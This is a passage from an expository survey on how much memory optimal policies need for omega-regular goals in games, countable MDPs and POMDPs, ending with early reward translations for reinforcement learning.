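In 2020 Patricia Bouyer, Stéphane Le Roux, Youssouf Oualhadj, Mickael Randour and Pierre Vandenhove extended the result from no memory to a fixed finite memory. The memory is a finite machine that reads only the labels of the moves, so the same machine works on any graph. Papers on the subject call the labels "colours" and this kind of memory "chromatic". The two properties now need to hold only for beginnings that leave the machine in the same state, and for loops that return it to the state it started in. If one machine is enough for each player on finite graphs where that player makes every move, it is also enough for both players in every finite game. A version for games with chance followed in 2021, where it is enough to check finite MDPs, in which one player faces only chance.

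The machine has to be the same for all graphs. Suppose each move adds −1, 0 or 1 to a running total, which starts at 0, and the agent succeeds if the total tends to infinity or returns to 0 infinitely often. An agent that controls a whole finite graph needs only finite memory, though the amount depends on the graph. If the agent can return to 0 infinitely often, it must visit some position twice with total 0, and it can repeat the moves it made in between. If it can make the total tend to infinity, the graph has a loop with a positive total, which the agent can repeat. A similar argument covers an opponent that controls the whole graph.

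Now the players take turns. The opponent can add 1 as often as it likes before passing, and the agent can then subtract 1 as often as it likes before passing back. The agent can win by keeping track of the total and subtracting until it reaches 0. An agent with $m$ memory states either passes after at most $m$ subtractions or subtracts forever and loses. So the opponent can raise the total to $m+1$ before each pass, and from then on the total stays between 1 and $m+1$. The agent therefore needs infinite memory against an opponent, although finite memory was enough for each player alone.

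### The converse on infinite graphs

Bouyer, Randour and Vandenhove (2023), in *Characterizing Omega-Regularity through Finite-Memory Determinacy of Games on Infinite Graphs*, proved the converse, so a goal is omega-regular exactly when some finite label-reading memory lets both players play optimally on every game graph, finite or infinite. An optimal policy here is a single policy that wins from every position where the player can win. The theorem covers games without chance, and in infinite MDPs even omega-regular goals can require infinite memory.

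One direction was already known, because the states of a parity automaton for the goal can serve as memory for both players. In 2006 Thomas Colcombet and Damian Niwiński had proved part of the other direction by showing that a goal is a parity goal if it doesn't depend on any finite beginning and neither player needs memory on any graph.

On infinite graphs, letting the memory vary from graph to graph makes no difference. If each machine failed on some graph, those graphs placed side by side would form a single infinite graph on which no machine is enough.

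To prove the new direction, suppose that a machine $M$ is enough for both players. The proof first shows that there are only finitely many classes of equivalent histories, where two histories are equivalent if the same continuations succeed after both. Suppose two histories leave $M$ in the same state and lead to the same position, where the agent can choose between two continuations. If one continuation succeeded only after the first history and the other only after the second, the agent could win in both cases, but only by choosing differently, which an agent that uses $M$ can't do. So the histories that leave $M$ in a given state can be ranked so that every continuation that succeeds after a lower history also succeeds after a higher one.

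If this ranking went down forever, one could build a game in which infinitely many of its histories lead to the same position. For each history, the agent could choose a continuation there that succeeds after that history but fails after the next one down. The agent could then win after any of the histories, but no single choice would work for all of them. A corresponding argument for the opponent shows that the ranking cannot go up forever either. The ranking for each state of $M$ therefore has finitely many levels, so there are finitely many classes in total.

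A goal with finitely many classes need not be omega-regular, as the bounded-response goal showed, so the proof also uses loops. A loop is a sequence of labels that takes $M$ from a state back to that state. After a given beginning, a loop is *winning* if repeating it forever leads to success, and *losing* otherwise. Suppose the opponent keeps returning to a position where it can choose among winning loops. An opponent that uses $M$ is in the same memory state each time, so it repeats one loop forever and loses. Since $M$ is enough for the opponent, no other policy can do better. Every sequence of winning loops therefore leads to success, even if no loop occurs twice. By the same reasoning, every sequence of losing loops leads to failure.

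A one-state memory fails this test for the goal "visit both A and B infinitely often", because a loop that visits only A loses, as does a loop that visits only B, but alternating the two wins. A memory with two states, "A next" and "B next", passes. Any loop from "A next" back to "A next" either never visits A and loses, or visits A and later B and wins.

The remaining step is to find the numbers for a parity automaton whose states are pairs of a state of $M$ and a class of equivalent histories. When a winning loop and a losing loop share a state, they can be combined into a longer loop. The loop that determines the longer loop's outcome *dominates* the other. Bouyer and colleagues show that this outcome doesn't depend on the order of the two loops or on how often each occurs.

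No state can have an endless chain of loops $W_1, L_1, W_2, L_2, \ldots$, alternately winning and losing, in which each dominates the next. Running such loops one after another would produce a history that both succeeds and fails. It would succeed because it can be grouped as $(W_1L_1)(W_2L_2)\cdots$, a series of winning loops, and fail because it can also be grouped as $W_1(L_1W_2)(L_2W_3)\cdots$, a series of losing loops after the first. A longer version of this argument covers loops that don't share a state and shows that there are only finitely many kinds of loop to rank.

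One can therefore number the loops so that dominating loops have larger numbers, winning loops have even numbers and losing loops have odd numbers. Giving each transition the smallest number of any loop that contains it produces a parity automaton for the goal. For "visit both A and B infinitely often", losing loops get 1 and winning loops get 2. The transitions that read A in "A next" and B in "B next" occur only in winning loops, so they get 2, and all others get 1. The robot used this same automaton to move between the two side rooms of the hall.

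The construction puts the numbers on transitions because putting them on states might require a larger automaton. Casares (2025) explains in *Transition-Based vs Stated-Based Acceptance for Automata over Infinite Words* that moving the numbers from states to transitions never requires extra states, but the reverse move can require more.

The proof uses only graphs on which one player makes all the choices, so it is enough to check each player alone, as on finite graphs. If $M$ is enough memory for each player alone, the proof guarantees only that $M$ combined with the classes is enough when they play against each other. Bouyer and colleagues don't know whether the extra memory is ever necessary. Goals that don't depend on any finite beginning of a play don't need it, because they have only one class.

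### Why the conditions are needed

The theorem fails if finite memory is enough only for the agent. For example, an agent with a bounded-response goal can manage with finite memory even on infinite graphs, but its opponent may need infinite memory. Other examples are much further from omega-regular. In *Infinite Lexicographic Products of Positional Objectives*, Casares, Ohlmann and colleagues (2026) prove that the agent needs no memory on any graph for the goal of visiting at least one of infinitely many rooms infinitely often. This goal is outside $\Pi^0_3$, so it is higher in the Borel hierarchy than any omega-regular goal. An opponent that picks the next room at every step can prevent success only by moving on to new rooms forever, which takes infinite memory.

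Mean-payoff goals show why the graphs have to include infinite ones. On finite graphs neither player needs memory, but consider an agent at a hub with infinitely many loops, numbered from 0. Loop $n$ consists of $n$ moves with reward 1 followed by $n+1$ moves with reward −1. Repeating it forever gives an average of $-1/(2n+1)$, which is below 0. But an agent that takes loops $0, 1, 2, \ldots$ in order has a total reward of $-(n+1)$ after loop $n$, and by then it has made

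$$1 + 3 + 5 + \cdots + (2n+1) = (n+1)^2$$

moves. Its average is $-1/(n+1)$, which tends to 0, so it succeeds. A deterministic agent with finite memory eventually repeats the same finite series of loops, so its average stays below 0. The mean-payoff goal is therefore not omega-regular. The opponent needs no memory for it even on infinite graphs, according to a result that Casares and Ohlmann cite.

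The theorem also depends on putting labels on moves and allowing infinitely many moves from one position. In a parity goal with infinitely many numbers, the agent succeeds if there is a smallest number seen infinitely often and it is even. If an opponent at a hub can choose among loops numbered 0, 2, 4 and so on, the opponent wins by choosing ever larger numbers, which requires infinite memory. If the numbers were on positions instead, the hub's own number would be seen again on every return, so there would always be a smallest number seen infinitely often. Erich Grädel and Igor Walukiewicz proved in 2006 that neither player needs memory for this goal when the numbers are on positions. The same is true with numbers on moves if every position has finitely many moves. In both settings, a goal that needs no memory may still not be omega-regular.

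Finally, the theorem covers only memory that reads labels. Memory that also reads positions can sometimes be exponentially smaller. Bouyer and colleagues leave open whether, on infinite graphs, some goal needs only finite memory if the memory reads positions too, but infinite memory if it reads only labels.

### Discounted sums

Reinforcement learning often discounts rewards by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 per step. This gives a yes-or-no goal if the agent succeeds when

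$$c_1 + \lambda c_2 + \lambda^2 c_3 + \cdots \ge 0,$$

where $c_i$ is the reward at step $i$. Bouyer and colleagues determine when this goal is omega-regular, for rational $\lambda$ and whole-number rewards from $-k$ to $k$. The condition on loops always holds, even with a single memory state, so the answer depends only on whether there are finitely many classes of equivalent histories.

The agent's surplus or deficit is easiest to track when rescaled at each step so that the next reward has weight 1. The rescaled amount, called the *gap* $g$, starts at 0, and a reward $c$ changes it to $(g+c)/\lambda$. If the gap reaches $k/(1-\lambda)$, success is certain, because even a reward of $-k$ at every later step can't turn it into a deficit. If it falls below $-k/(1-\lambda)$, failure is certain.

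With $\lambda = 1/2$ and rewards from −2 to 2, a reward $c$ changes the gap from $g$ to $2(g+c)$. While the outcome is open, the gap can only be −4, −2, 0 or 2. These four values, certain success and certain failure make six classes, so the goal is omega-regular. From a gap of −4, the agent can succeed only by earning 2 at every step from then on.

With $\lambda = 2/3$ and rewards −1, 0 and 1, the gap changes from $g$ to $\tfrac32(g+c)$. The rewards 1, −1, 0, 0, −1 produce the gaps

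$$\tfrac32,\quad \tfrac34,\quad \tfrac98,\quad \tfrac{27}{16},\quad \tfrac{33}{32}.$$

The denominator doubles at every step, so no gap ever recurs. The series can continue forever without deciding the outcome, and different gaps allow different successful continuations. So there are infinitely many classes, and the goal isn't omega-regular.

In general, the goal is omega-regular if and only if $\lambda = 1/n$ for a whole number $n$, or $k < 1/\lambda - 1$. In the second case, the discount is so steep that the first nonzero reward decides the outcome, and neither player needs memory. If rewards of −1 and 1 are possible, the goal isn't omega-regular for any discount factor above one half, including common choices such as 0.9 and 0.99. When the goal isn't omega-regular, no fixed finite label-reading memory is enough for both players on all infinite graphs, although neither player needs memory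 on finite graphs. Maximising the expected discounted sum, the usual task in reinforcement learning, is a different problem, and it also needs no memory in a finite MDP.

### Computing the exact memory

The size of a parity automaton is only an upper limit on the memory that an omega-regular goal needs. Until 2025, nobody knew whether an algorithm could compute the exact amount, even for topologically open omega-regular goals. Casares and Ohlmann found such an algorithm by identifying a property of automata that corresponds exactly to memory $k$.

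A goal has memory at most $k$ exactly when the states of some deterministic parity automaton for it can be divided into $k$ groups, and *silent transitions* added within the groups, without making the automaton accept any new history. A silent transition changes the state without reading a label. For any two states $q$ and $q'$ in the same group and every positive even number $x$ up to the automaton's largest, the added transitions must include one from $q$ to $q'$ numbered $x$ or one from $q'$ to $q$ numbered $x-1$.

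A silent transition from $q$ to $q'$ means roughly that $q$ is at least as good as $q'$, so an agent in $q$ can safely act as if it were in $q'$. The agent then needs to remember only the group. When it reaches a given position, the automaton may be in any of several states of that group, depending on the history. The agent acts as if it were in the worst state from which it can still win. The robot with a battery did the same when it chose moves that would be safe with the minimum charge. The numbers on the silent transitions ensure that the agent still succeeds even if it makes this kind of substitution infinitely often.

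For "reach B within ten steps", the automaton has to count, but having more steps left is always at least as good as having fewer. Silent transitions from "seven steps left" to "six steps left" therefore add no new histories. All the states fit into one group, so the agent needs no memory on any graph. For "visit both A and B infinitely often", this automaton needs two groups. States in the same group must allow a silent transition in at least one direction, and "A next" and "B next" allow neither. A silent transition from "A next" to "B next" would make the automaton accept a history that visits only B, and the reverse would make it accept one that visits only A.

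The test implies that deciding whether a goal has memory at most $k$ is in NP. If the original automaton has $n$ states, the test needs only an automaton with at most $kn$ states. An algorithm can guess this automaton and its silent transitions, then check in polynomial time that it accepts the right histories. The same method works for label-reading memory, for which the problem is NP-complete. Casares and Ohlmann leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for memory that also sees positions.

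They also prove that an omega-regular goal needs the same amount of memory on finite and infinite graphs. If $k$ memory states are too few on some infinite graph, they are also too few on some finite graph whose size is at most triply exponential in the size of the automaton. Mean-payoff goals have no such guarantee.

Finding this memory requires considering graphs with an opponent. Suppose there are $n$ rooms, and the agent has to visit at least two different ones infinitely often. An agent that makes all the choices needs only two memory states, because it can pick two rooms and alternate between them. Now suppose that in each round the agent rules out one room and the opponent sends it to any other. The agent succeeds by always ruling out the room it visited last, which takes $n$ memory states. With fewer states, there is some room the agent never rules out, so the opponent can send it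 there every time. The earlier results made it possible to check each player alone because they limited the label-reading memory of both players, whereas here only the agent's memory matters.

### Combining goals

Casares and Ohlmann prove that the union of two goals with memory $k_1$ and $k_2$, which is satisfied by meeting either goal, has memory at most $k_1k_2$ if at least one of the goals is *prefix-increasing*, meaning that a successful history remains successful when labels are added at the beginning. The result holds for all omega-regular goals with this property. It also holds for goals recognised by a deterministic parity automaton with infinitely many states, provided the automaton uses finitely many numbers. This larger class includes battery and mean-payoff goals.

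The bound can't be lower in general. Suppose there are $k_1$ offices and $k_2$ workshops, and the agent has to visit either two different offices or two different workshops infinitely often. The separate goals have memory $k_1$ and $k_2$, and their union has memory exactly $k_1k_2$.

The bound can fail if no goal is prefix-increasing. The goals "start with A, A" and "start with B, B" each need no memory. Their union needs two memory states if the opponent chooses the first label and the agent must then match it from the same position whichever label was chosen.

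The result settles part of a conjecture that Eryk Kopczyński made in 2008. He conjectured that if an agent needs no memory for either of two goals, and neither goal depends on any finite beginning, then the agent needs no memory for their union. In 2024 Alexander Kozachinskiy found a counterexample on finite graphs, using goals that aren't omega-regular. The version for all graphs remains open, because a goal that needs no memory on finite graphs may need it on infinite ones. In November 2026 Casares and colleagues still listed that version among the major open problems of the field.

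## 2013 to 2026: infinite state spaces and hidden states

The theorem that every omega-regular goal has a finite-memory optimal policy assumes that the MDP has finitely many states and that the agent always knows the current state. Both assumptions can fail in practice. An unbounded queue has infinitely many states, and a robot with imprecise sensors may not know exactly where it is. Without these assumptions, every finite-memory policy may fail at a very simple goal, even if infinite-memory policies almost always succeed.

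### A ladder with no best rung

An agent on a ladder with infinitely many rungs, numbered from 0, wants to reach a target. At each step it either climbs one rung or jumps. A jump from rung $n$ reaches the target with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$ and otherwise ends in a pit that the agent can never leave. As with the agent that could wait before tossing coins, the value is 1 but no policy attains it, because jumping later is always safer.

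This environment is an ordinary MDP because the current rung is part of the state. Kiefer and colleagues point out that a finite machine with a single integer counter can implement a ladder of this kind, so the environment can have a finite description. The counter could go up by one for each rung climbed. After the jump, it could go down by one for each toss of a fair coin, and the agent would land in the pit only if every toss came up tails.

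A policy doesn't need memory to do well here, since the memoryless policy "jump from rung 20" fails less than once in a million attempts. Donald Ornstein proved in 1969 that reachability goals have memoryless ε-optimal policies in every MDP with countably many states, and that if some policy reaches the target with probability 1, a memoryless one does too.

Proofs about finite MDPs often use the fact that a finite set of positive probabilities has a smallest element. If the agent's chance of reaching the target never falls below a fixed positive number, it reaches the target with probability 1. In an infinite MDP, the chance can be positive in every state but get arbitrarily close to 0. For example, a gambler who wins each one-coin bet with probability 0.6 could go broke from any fortune, but the probability of ever going broke from $k$ coins is $(2/3)^k$.

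### When every finite-memory policy fails

Now let a successful jump take the agent back to rung 0, and let the goal be to visit rung 0 infinitely often. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2019), in *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs*, use an MDP of this form as their first example. Suppose that on lap $j$ the agent jumps from rung $k + j$. The probability that it ever lands in the pit is at most

$$\sum_{j \ge 1} 2^{-(k+j)} = 2^{-k}.$$

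With $k = 10$, the agent succeeds with probability above 99.9 percent. The value is therefore 1, although again no policy attains it.

Every finite-memory policy succeeds with probability 0. An agent with $m$ memory states starts each lap in one of them. From each, its probability of completing the lap is below 1, since it may fall when it jumps and never gets back if it doesn't jump. Let $q$ be the largest of these $m$ probabilities. The agent completes $n$ laps with probability at most $q^n$, which tends to 0. If it always jumps from rung 20, it lasts about a million laps on average but eventually falls. As in the repeated game with the snowball, success requires ever smaller risks, but here the agent has no opponent.

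A small change gives the problem an optimal policy without making finite memory any more useful. The pit becomes a puddle, from which the agent returns to rung 0, and the goal is to visit rung 0 infinitely often but the puddle only finitely often. This is a parity goal in which rung 0 has the number 2, the puddle 3 and all other states 1. If an agent jumps from rung $j$ on lap $j$, the expected number of times it lands in the puddle is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \cdots = 1$, so with probability 1 it lands there only finitely often and succeeds. For any agent with finite memory, there is some $q < 1$ such that it completes each lap without landing in the puddle with probability at most $q$. The probability that it does so on every lap from some point on is therefore 0, so it fails with probability 1.

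In 2017, Kiefer and colleagues determined which parity goals can require infinite memory. They grouped the goals by the numbers they use, such as 1 and 2 for "visit the target infinitely often", or 0 and 1 for "from some point on, stay in the target". For each group, either memoryless deterministic policies are enough in every countable MDP, or there is an MDP in which every finite-memory policy, even a randomized one, succeeds with probability 0 although better policies exist. Finite memory is therefore enough for a group only if memoryless policies are. This dichotomy holds both for optimal policies, where they exist, and for ε-optimal ones, but the groups that require infinite memory differ between the two cases. The result applies to parity goals whose numbers are assigned to the MDP's states. For other omega-regular goals, the agent may also have to track an automaton's state, as in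 a finite MDP.

### Policies with a step counter

The agent on the ladder only has to remember how many steps it has taken. A *step-counter policy*, which the literature calls a "Markov strategy", uses only this count and the current state. With $k = 10$, the first lap takes 12 steps, the second 13 and the third 14, so an agent that hasn't fallen is on rung 0 at steps 0, 12, 25 and 39. An agent on rung 0 at step 25 is starting its third lap and should climb to rung 13.

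Becoming more careful as quickly as possible isn't always the right schedule. Another example that Kiefer and colleagues discuss amounts to a machine with a dial. On each turn at setting $i$, the machine hits a target with probability $2^{-i}$, breaks for good with probability $3^{-i}$, and otherwise does nothing. The goal is to hit the target infinitely often. An agent that moves the dial up by one after every turn can expect at most one hit in total, so with probability 1 it gets only finitely many. It does better to stay at setting $i$ for $2^i$ turns, which gives it at least a 63 percent chance of a hit at each setting if the machine doesn't break. If it starts at setting $m$, the machine ever breaks with probability at most

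$$\sum_{i \ge m} 2^i \cdot 3^{-i} = 3\left(\tfrac23\right)^m,$$

which is less than one in a thousand for $m = 20$. A step counter is enough here too, because the schedule is fixed in advance.

In 1979 Theodore Hill asked whether step-counter policies can always come arbitrarily close to the value when the goal is to visit a target infinitely often. Hill had proved that they can if the agent has a choice in only finitely many states. The general question stayed open for forty years, until Kiefer and colleagues found an MDP with value 1 in which every step-counter policy succeeds with probability 0.

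The MDP is an endless series of mazes of growing size, and the agent enters maze $n$ with probability $1/n$. At each junction, one direction may lead to a target but also carries a risk of a fatal trap, while the other avoids both. A maze contains many targets, but the agent gains nothing from visiting a second one in the same maze, so it should take risks until it finds one and then play safe until the next maze. But it can reach the same junction before or after finding a target. A memoryless agent has to take the same risk in both cases, but one bit of memory is enough to tell them apart.

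For a memoryless policy, let $t_n$ be the probability that an agent in maze $n$ reaches a target without meeting a trap, and $d_n$ the probability that it meets a trap. The hard part of the proof is showing that $d_n \ge 0.008\, t_n$ in every maze, even for randomized policies. The agent has a chance of surviving forever only if $\sum_n d_n/n$ is finite, and a chance of reaching infinitely many targets only if $\sum_n t_n/n$ is infinite. By the inequality, these conditions can't both hold. Kiefer and colleagues then lengthen some of the paths so that all routes from the start to a given state take the same number of steps. A step counter then gives the agent no information that the state doesn't already provide.

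Finite-memory policies fail in the ladder, and step-counter policies fail in the mazes. If a fair coin decides at the start which of the two MDPs the agent enters, the value is still 1, but no finite-memory or step-counter policy succeeds with probability above 1/2.

### One more bit

A step counter and one extra bit are always enough to get within ε of the value for this goal. To keep visiting the target, the agent may have to repeatedly accept a slightly lower chance of success, and these losses must add up to less than ε. The policy therefore divides time into periods, each with a smaller allowance for losses than the one before. Within each period, the agent tries to visit the target once. The bit records whether it has done so, and if it has, the agent moves on to the next period.

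In 2020, Kiefer and colleagues proved that a counter and one bit are enough for every parity goal, however many numbers it uses. A simpler argument gives a weaker bound. By Lévy's zero–one law, the probability of success given the history tends to 1 or 0 as the history grows, with probability 1. A successful agent therefore becomes more and more certain to win by some particular even number. Eventually, it could pick that number as its target and treat all larger numbers as fatal. But it would have to remember its choice, because an agent that keeps switching between even numbers can lose. With eight even numbers, this would take three more bits. The 2020 proof avoids these extra bits by fixing the agent's choices on larger and larger parts of the state space, so that with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ the agent never switches. A more elaborate version of the construction shows that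 if an optimal policy exists, so does one that uses only a counter and one bit.

The memory that is always enough, and that some MDPs require, is as follows:

| Goal | For an ε-optimal policy | For an optimal policy, if one exists |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | none | none |
| Never enter a pit | step counter | none |
| From some point on, stay in the target (numbers 0 and 1) | step counter | step counter |
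| Visit the target infinitely often (numbers 1 and 2) | counter and one bit | none |
| Parity with numbers 0, 1 and 2 | counter and one bit | step counter |
| Parity with numbers 1, 2 and 3, or more | counter and one bit | counter and one bit |

If every state has only finitely many possible successors, all the entries that read "step counter" become "none", while those with the extra bit stay the same. When the only goal is to avoid the pit, one of finitely many successors always has the highest value, and an agent that always picks such a successor is optimal without any memory. On the ladder, for example, each rung offers only two moves, and the agent can climb forever. If a state has infinitely many successors, there may be no highest value. Suppose that at every step the agent must name a number $n$ and then falls into the pit with probability $2^{-n}$. An agent that names $k+1$, $k+2$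 and so on survives forever with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$, whereas an agent with finite memory is certain to fall eventually.

*Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Mayr and Munday, 2022) extended the results to goals about real-valued rewards, such as the goal that for every $\delta > 0$, rewards above $-\delta$ occur infinitely often. The sequence $-\tfrac12, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac14, \ldots$ meets this goal even though all its rewards are negative. A step counter and one bit are again enough for an ε-optimal policy, and sometimes necessary. If an optimal policy exists, a step counter alone is enough, and so is randomization without any memory. For example, suppose there is a single state with infinitely many loops, whose rewards are $-1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac13, \ldots$. A deterministic agent with finite memory uses only finitely many loops,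 so its rewards stay below some negative number and it fails. A memoryless agent that picks loops at random, giving each a positive probability, takes every loop infinitely often with probability 1 and succeeds.

### A kiln without a window

In a *partially observed MDP*, or POMDP, the agent sees an observation, which several states may share, instead of the state itself. Its policy can use only its past observations and actions. When states are hidden, the ladder reappears even with finitely many states.

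Suppose a robot fires pots in a kiln, one at a time. A pot starts soft, and each minute a soft pot hardens with probability 1/2. If the robot opens the kiln when the pot is hard, it takes the pot out and puts in a new one. If it opens the kiln while the pot is still soft, the pot explodes and destroys the kiln. The goal is to take out infinitely many pots. Four states are enough to describe this: the pot is soft, the pot is hard, the robot has just taken out a pot, or the kiln is destroyed.

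If the kiln has a window, the robot can watch until the pot is hard, which always works and needs no memory. Without a window, a pot that has been in the kiln for $n$ minutes is still soft with probability $2^{-n}$, so waiting $n$ minutes is like climbing to rung $n$. A robot that waits $k + j$ minutes for the $j$th pot keeps the kiln forever with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$. A finite-memory robot fails with probability 1, because it either destroys the kiln or eventually stops opening it.

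The agent's *belief* is the probability of each hidden state, given everything the agent has observed and done. The agent can update its belief after each observation, and if the goal depends only on observations, the POMDP is equivalent to an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs and observations. This MDP can have infinitely many states even when the POMDP has very few. In the kiln, the probability that the pot is soft can be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so storing the belief can take unlimited memory. Besides the belief, the robot has to know how many pots it has fired or how much time has passed, because if it opens the kiln whenever the risk falls below one in a million, it will still destroy the kiln eventually.

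If a soft pot breaks without damaging the kiln, the robot can aim for infinitely many good pots and only finitely many broken ones. Like the agent with the puddle, it succeeds with probability 1 by waiting $j$ minutes for the $j$th pot. This goal has an optimal policy, but none with finite memory.

### Deciding whether a good policy exists

Hidden states also make some problems *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly for every input. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) starts from two earlier results of this kind. It is undecidable whether some policy meets a given parity goal with probability 1, even for goals of the form "from some point on, stay in the target". It is also undecidable whether some policy does so with positive probability, even if the goal is just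 to visit a target infinitely often.

The value cannot be computed either, even approximately. No algorithm can always tell whether some policy reaches the target with probability at least 99 percent or no policy does so with probability above 1 percent, even when one of the two is guaranteed to be true.

Some special cases are decidable. Deciding whether an agent can, with probability 1, reach a target, avoid one forever or visit one infinitely often is *EXPTIME-complete*, which means it can be done in exponential time but not in polynomial time. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) showed that these tasks can require exponentially many memory states but never more. Reaching a target with positive probability requires no memory, because an agent that always acts at random has some chance of following any path to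 the target.

The proofs of undecidability for success with probability 1 or with positive probability depend on infinite-memory policies. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol argue that practical controllers have finite memory, so the useful question is whether a finite-memory policy works. They prove that this is decidable for every parity goal, whether success must have probability 1 or only positive probability, and that both problems are EXPTIME-complete. If any finite-memory policy works in a POMDP with $n$ states and a goal with $d$ numbers, one with at most $2^{3dn}$ memory states does. For the four-state kiln and a goal with two numbers, this limit is $2^{24}$, or about 17 million.

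The proof of such a bound starts from any finite-memory policy that works, however large, and merges some of its memory states. The merging depends on which sets of numbers the agent could see infinitely often from each hidden state. In a merged memory state, the policy picks at random among all the actions it could have taken in the original ones. The main step is to show that these additional actions don't create new ways to fail. The number of merged states depends only on the POMDP and the goal, not on the size of the original policy.

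Restricting policies to finite memory can change the answer, though. For the kiln that explodes, the algorithm would correctly report that no finite-memory policy has a positive chance of success, although a robot that keeps count can succeed more than 99.9 percent of the time. Computing the best achievable probability remains undecidable even for finite-memory policies.

### Why a list of possible states is not enough

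Earlier algorithms for the decidable cases mostly tracked the set of states the agent might be in, ignoring their probabilities. This takes finite memory because there are only finitely many such sets. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example where tracking these sets is not enough, but a different finite memory works.

A robot is in one of six rooms that look the same to it. Four are good, and the other two, $Y$ and $Y'$, are bad. The goal is to visit the bad rooms only finitely often. The robot has two actions, $a$ and $b$:

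| Room | After $a$ | After $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ | $X'$ | $Y$ |
| $X'$ | $Y'$ | $X$ |
| $Z$ | $Y$ | $Z'$ |
| $Z'$ | $Z$ | $Y'$ |
| $Y$ | $X$ or $Z$, at random | $X$ or $Z$, at random |
| $Y'$ | $X'$ or $Z'$, at random | $X'$ or $Z'$, at random |

The robot starts in a random room, and all six rooms remain possible whatever it does. A robot that relies only on the set of possible rooms must therefore always play $a$, always play $b$, or choose between them at random with fixed probabilities. In each case it visits the bad rooms infinitely often with probability 1.

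A robot that alternates between $a$ and $b$ succeeds, and it needs only two memory states to do so. If it plays $a$ in $X$ and $b$ in $X'$, it moves back and forth between these two rooms forever. It does the same between $Z$ and $Z'$ if it plays $b$ in $Z$ and $a$ in $Z'$. If it plays the wrong action for its room, it enters a bad room. Each time, it has a 50 percent chance of entering one of these two cycles from there, so with probability 1 it eventually does.

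Tracking only the set can also make an agent's prospects look worse than they are. In an example by Chatterjee and colleagues, roughly, a hidden coin toss puts the agent either in a room that is safe forever or in one that may collapse at every step. Until a collapse happens, both rooms remain possible. An algorithm that treated this pair of rooms as a single state, with a fixed chance of collapse at each step, would calculate that a collapse is certain, even though the agent is in the safe room and survives half the time.

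### Hidden states and uncertain probabilities

All of this assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities. In a *robust POMDP*, the designer knows only a range for each one, such as a 5 to 20 percent chance that a door jams. The probabilities can change at every step to any values within their ranges, and the agent has to prepare for the worst case.

Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, proved that this is equivalent to playing against an opponent in a game with chance and hidden states. They assume that the environment chooses separately for each state and action, and that each range is a *polytope*, a shape with finitely many corners. After the agent acts, the opponent picks a corner, and it can produce any probabilities in the range by randomizing over the corners. Translating games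 into robust POMDPs is harder, because an opponent in a game may get a new observation just before it moves, whereas the environment in a robust POMDP has to respond to the agent's action at once. They therefore insert an extra step that gives the environment the same observation in time. This translation preserves whether a policy uses finite or infinite memory.

The equivalence lets them take over known results about games. When the environment sees the state and the agent doesn't, the complexity of deciding what the agent can guarantee is as follows:

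| Goal | Success in every possible history | Success with probability 1 | Value equal to 1 | Value at least a given $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a target forever | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| Reach a target | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable |
| Visit a target infinitely often | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable |
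| From some point on, stay in the target | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Omega-regular in general | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

The first column is decidable for all omega-regular goals because it doesn't depend on the exact probabilities. The agent must ensure that every hidden history consistent with its observations meets the goal. When the goal is omega-regular, the observation sequences with this property also form an omega-regular goal, so the Büchi-Landweber theorem applies and finite memory is enough. In the kiln example, no policy achieves this certainty, because a pot could stay soft for any length of time.

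The last three columns match the results Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol list for POMDPs with known probabilities, so uncertainty about the probabilities doesn't move any of these problems into a harder class. When the agent sees the state, though, all the problems in the table are decidable even with uncertain probabilities. If the environment also has a limited view of the state, nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide if the agent can reach a target, or visit one infinitely often, with probability 1.

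## 2018 to 2026: learning policies for these goals from experience

An omega-regular goal in a finite MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless on the product with the goal's automaton. There are only finitely many such policies, so a learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities only has to find the best of them. For "reach B within ten steps", it could try each policy ten thousand times and count the successes. This doesn't work for "visit B infinitely often", because the learner can't tell after any finite number of steps whether a trial will succeed. Whether a robot has visited B a thousand times or not at all, it may still go on to succeed or fail.

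Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise either the long-run average of numerical rewards or their *discounted* sum, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. Researchers have therefore tried to translate goals into rewards on the product. The learner can build the product as it goes along, since the designer supplies the automaton. Many of these methods are *model-free*, meaning they never estimate the transition probabilities. *Q-learning*, the best-known model-free algorithm, keeps an estimate, for each state and action, of the score the agent can reach after taking that action, and updates it after every step.

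### Rewards that mislead

Early attempts used *Rabin automata*, which have a list of pairs, each made up of red and green transitions. A Rabin automaton accepts if, for at least one pair, the red transitions occur finitely often and the green ones infinitely often. In 2014 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed choosing one pair, rewarding its green transitions and penalising its red ones. They claimed that if the goal can be achieved with probability 1, for some pair and large enough penalties, every policy that maximises the rewards achieves it. Hahn, Perez and colleagues gave two counterexamples in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

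In one of them, four rooms form a square. The robot starts in one corner, the two neighbouring corners are good, and the opposite corner is dangerous. The goal is to settle in either good room without ever entering the dangerous one. In each room the robot can rest or go, and going takes it to one of the two adjacent rooms, say with probability 1/2 each. The robot is certain to succeed if it goes once and then keeps resting.

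But the automaton has a separate pair for each good room, so rewards based on one pair penalise the robot for resting in the other good room. A robot that lands there earns more on average if it goes again, even though this takes it into the dangerous room half the time. If $x$ is its probability of ending up in the rewarded room, then

$$x = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12\, x,$$

so $x = 2/3$. The other pair leads to the same result.

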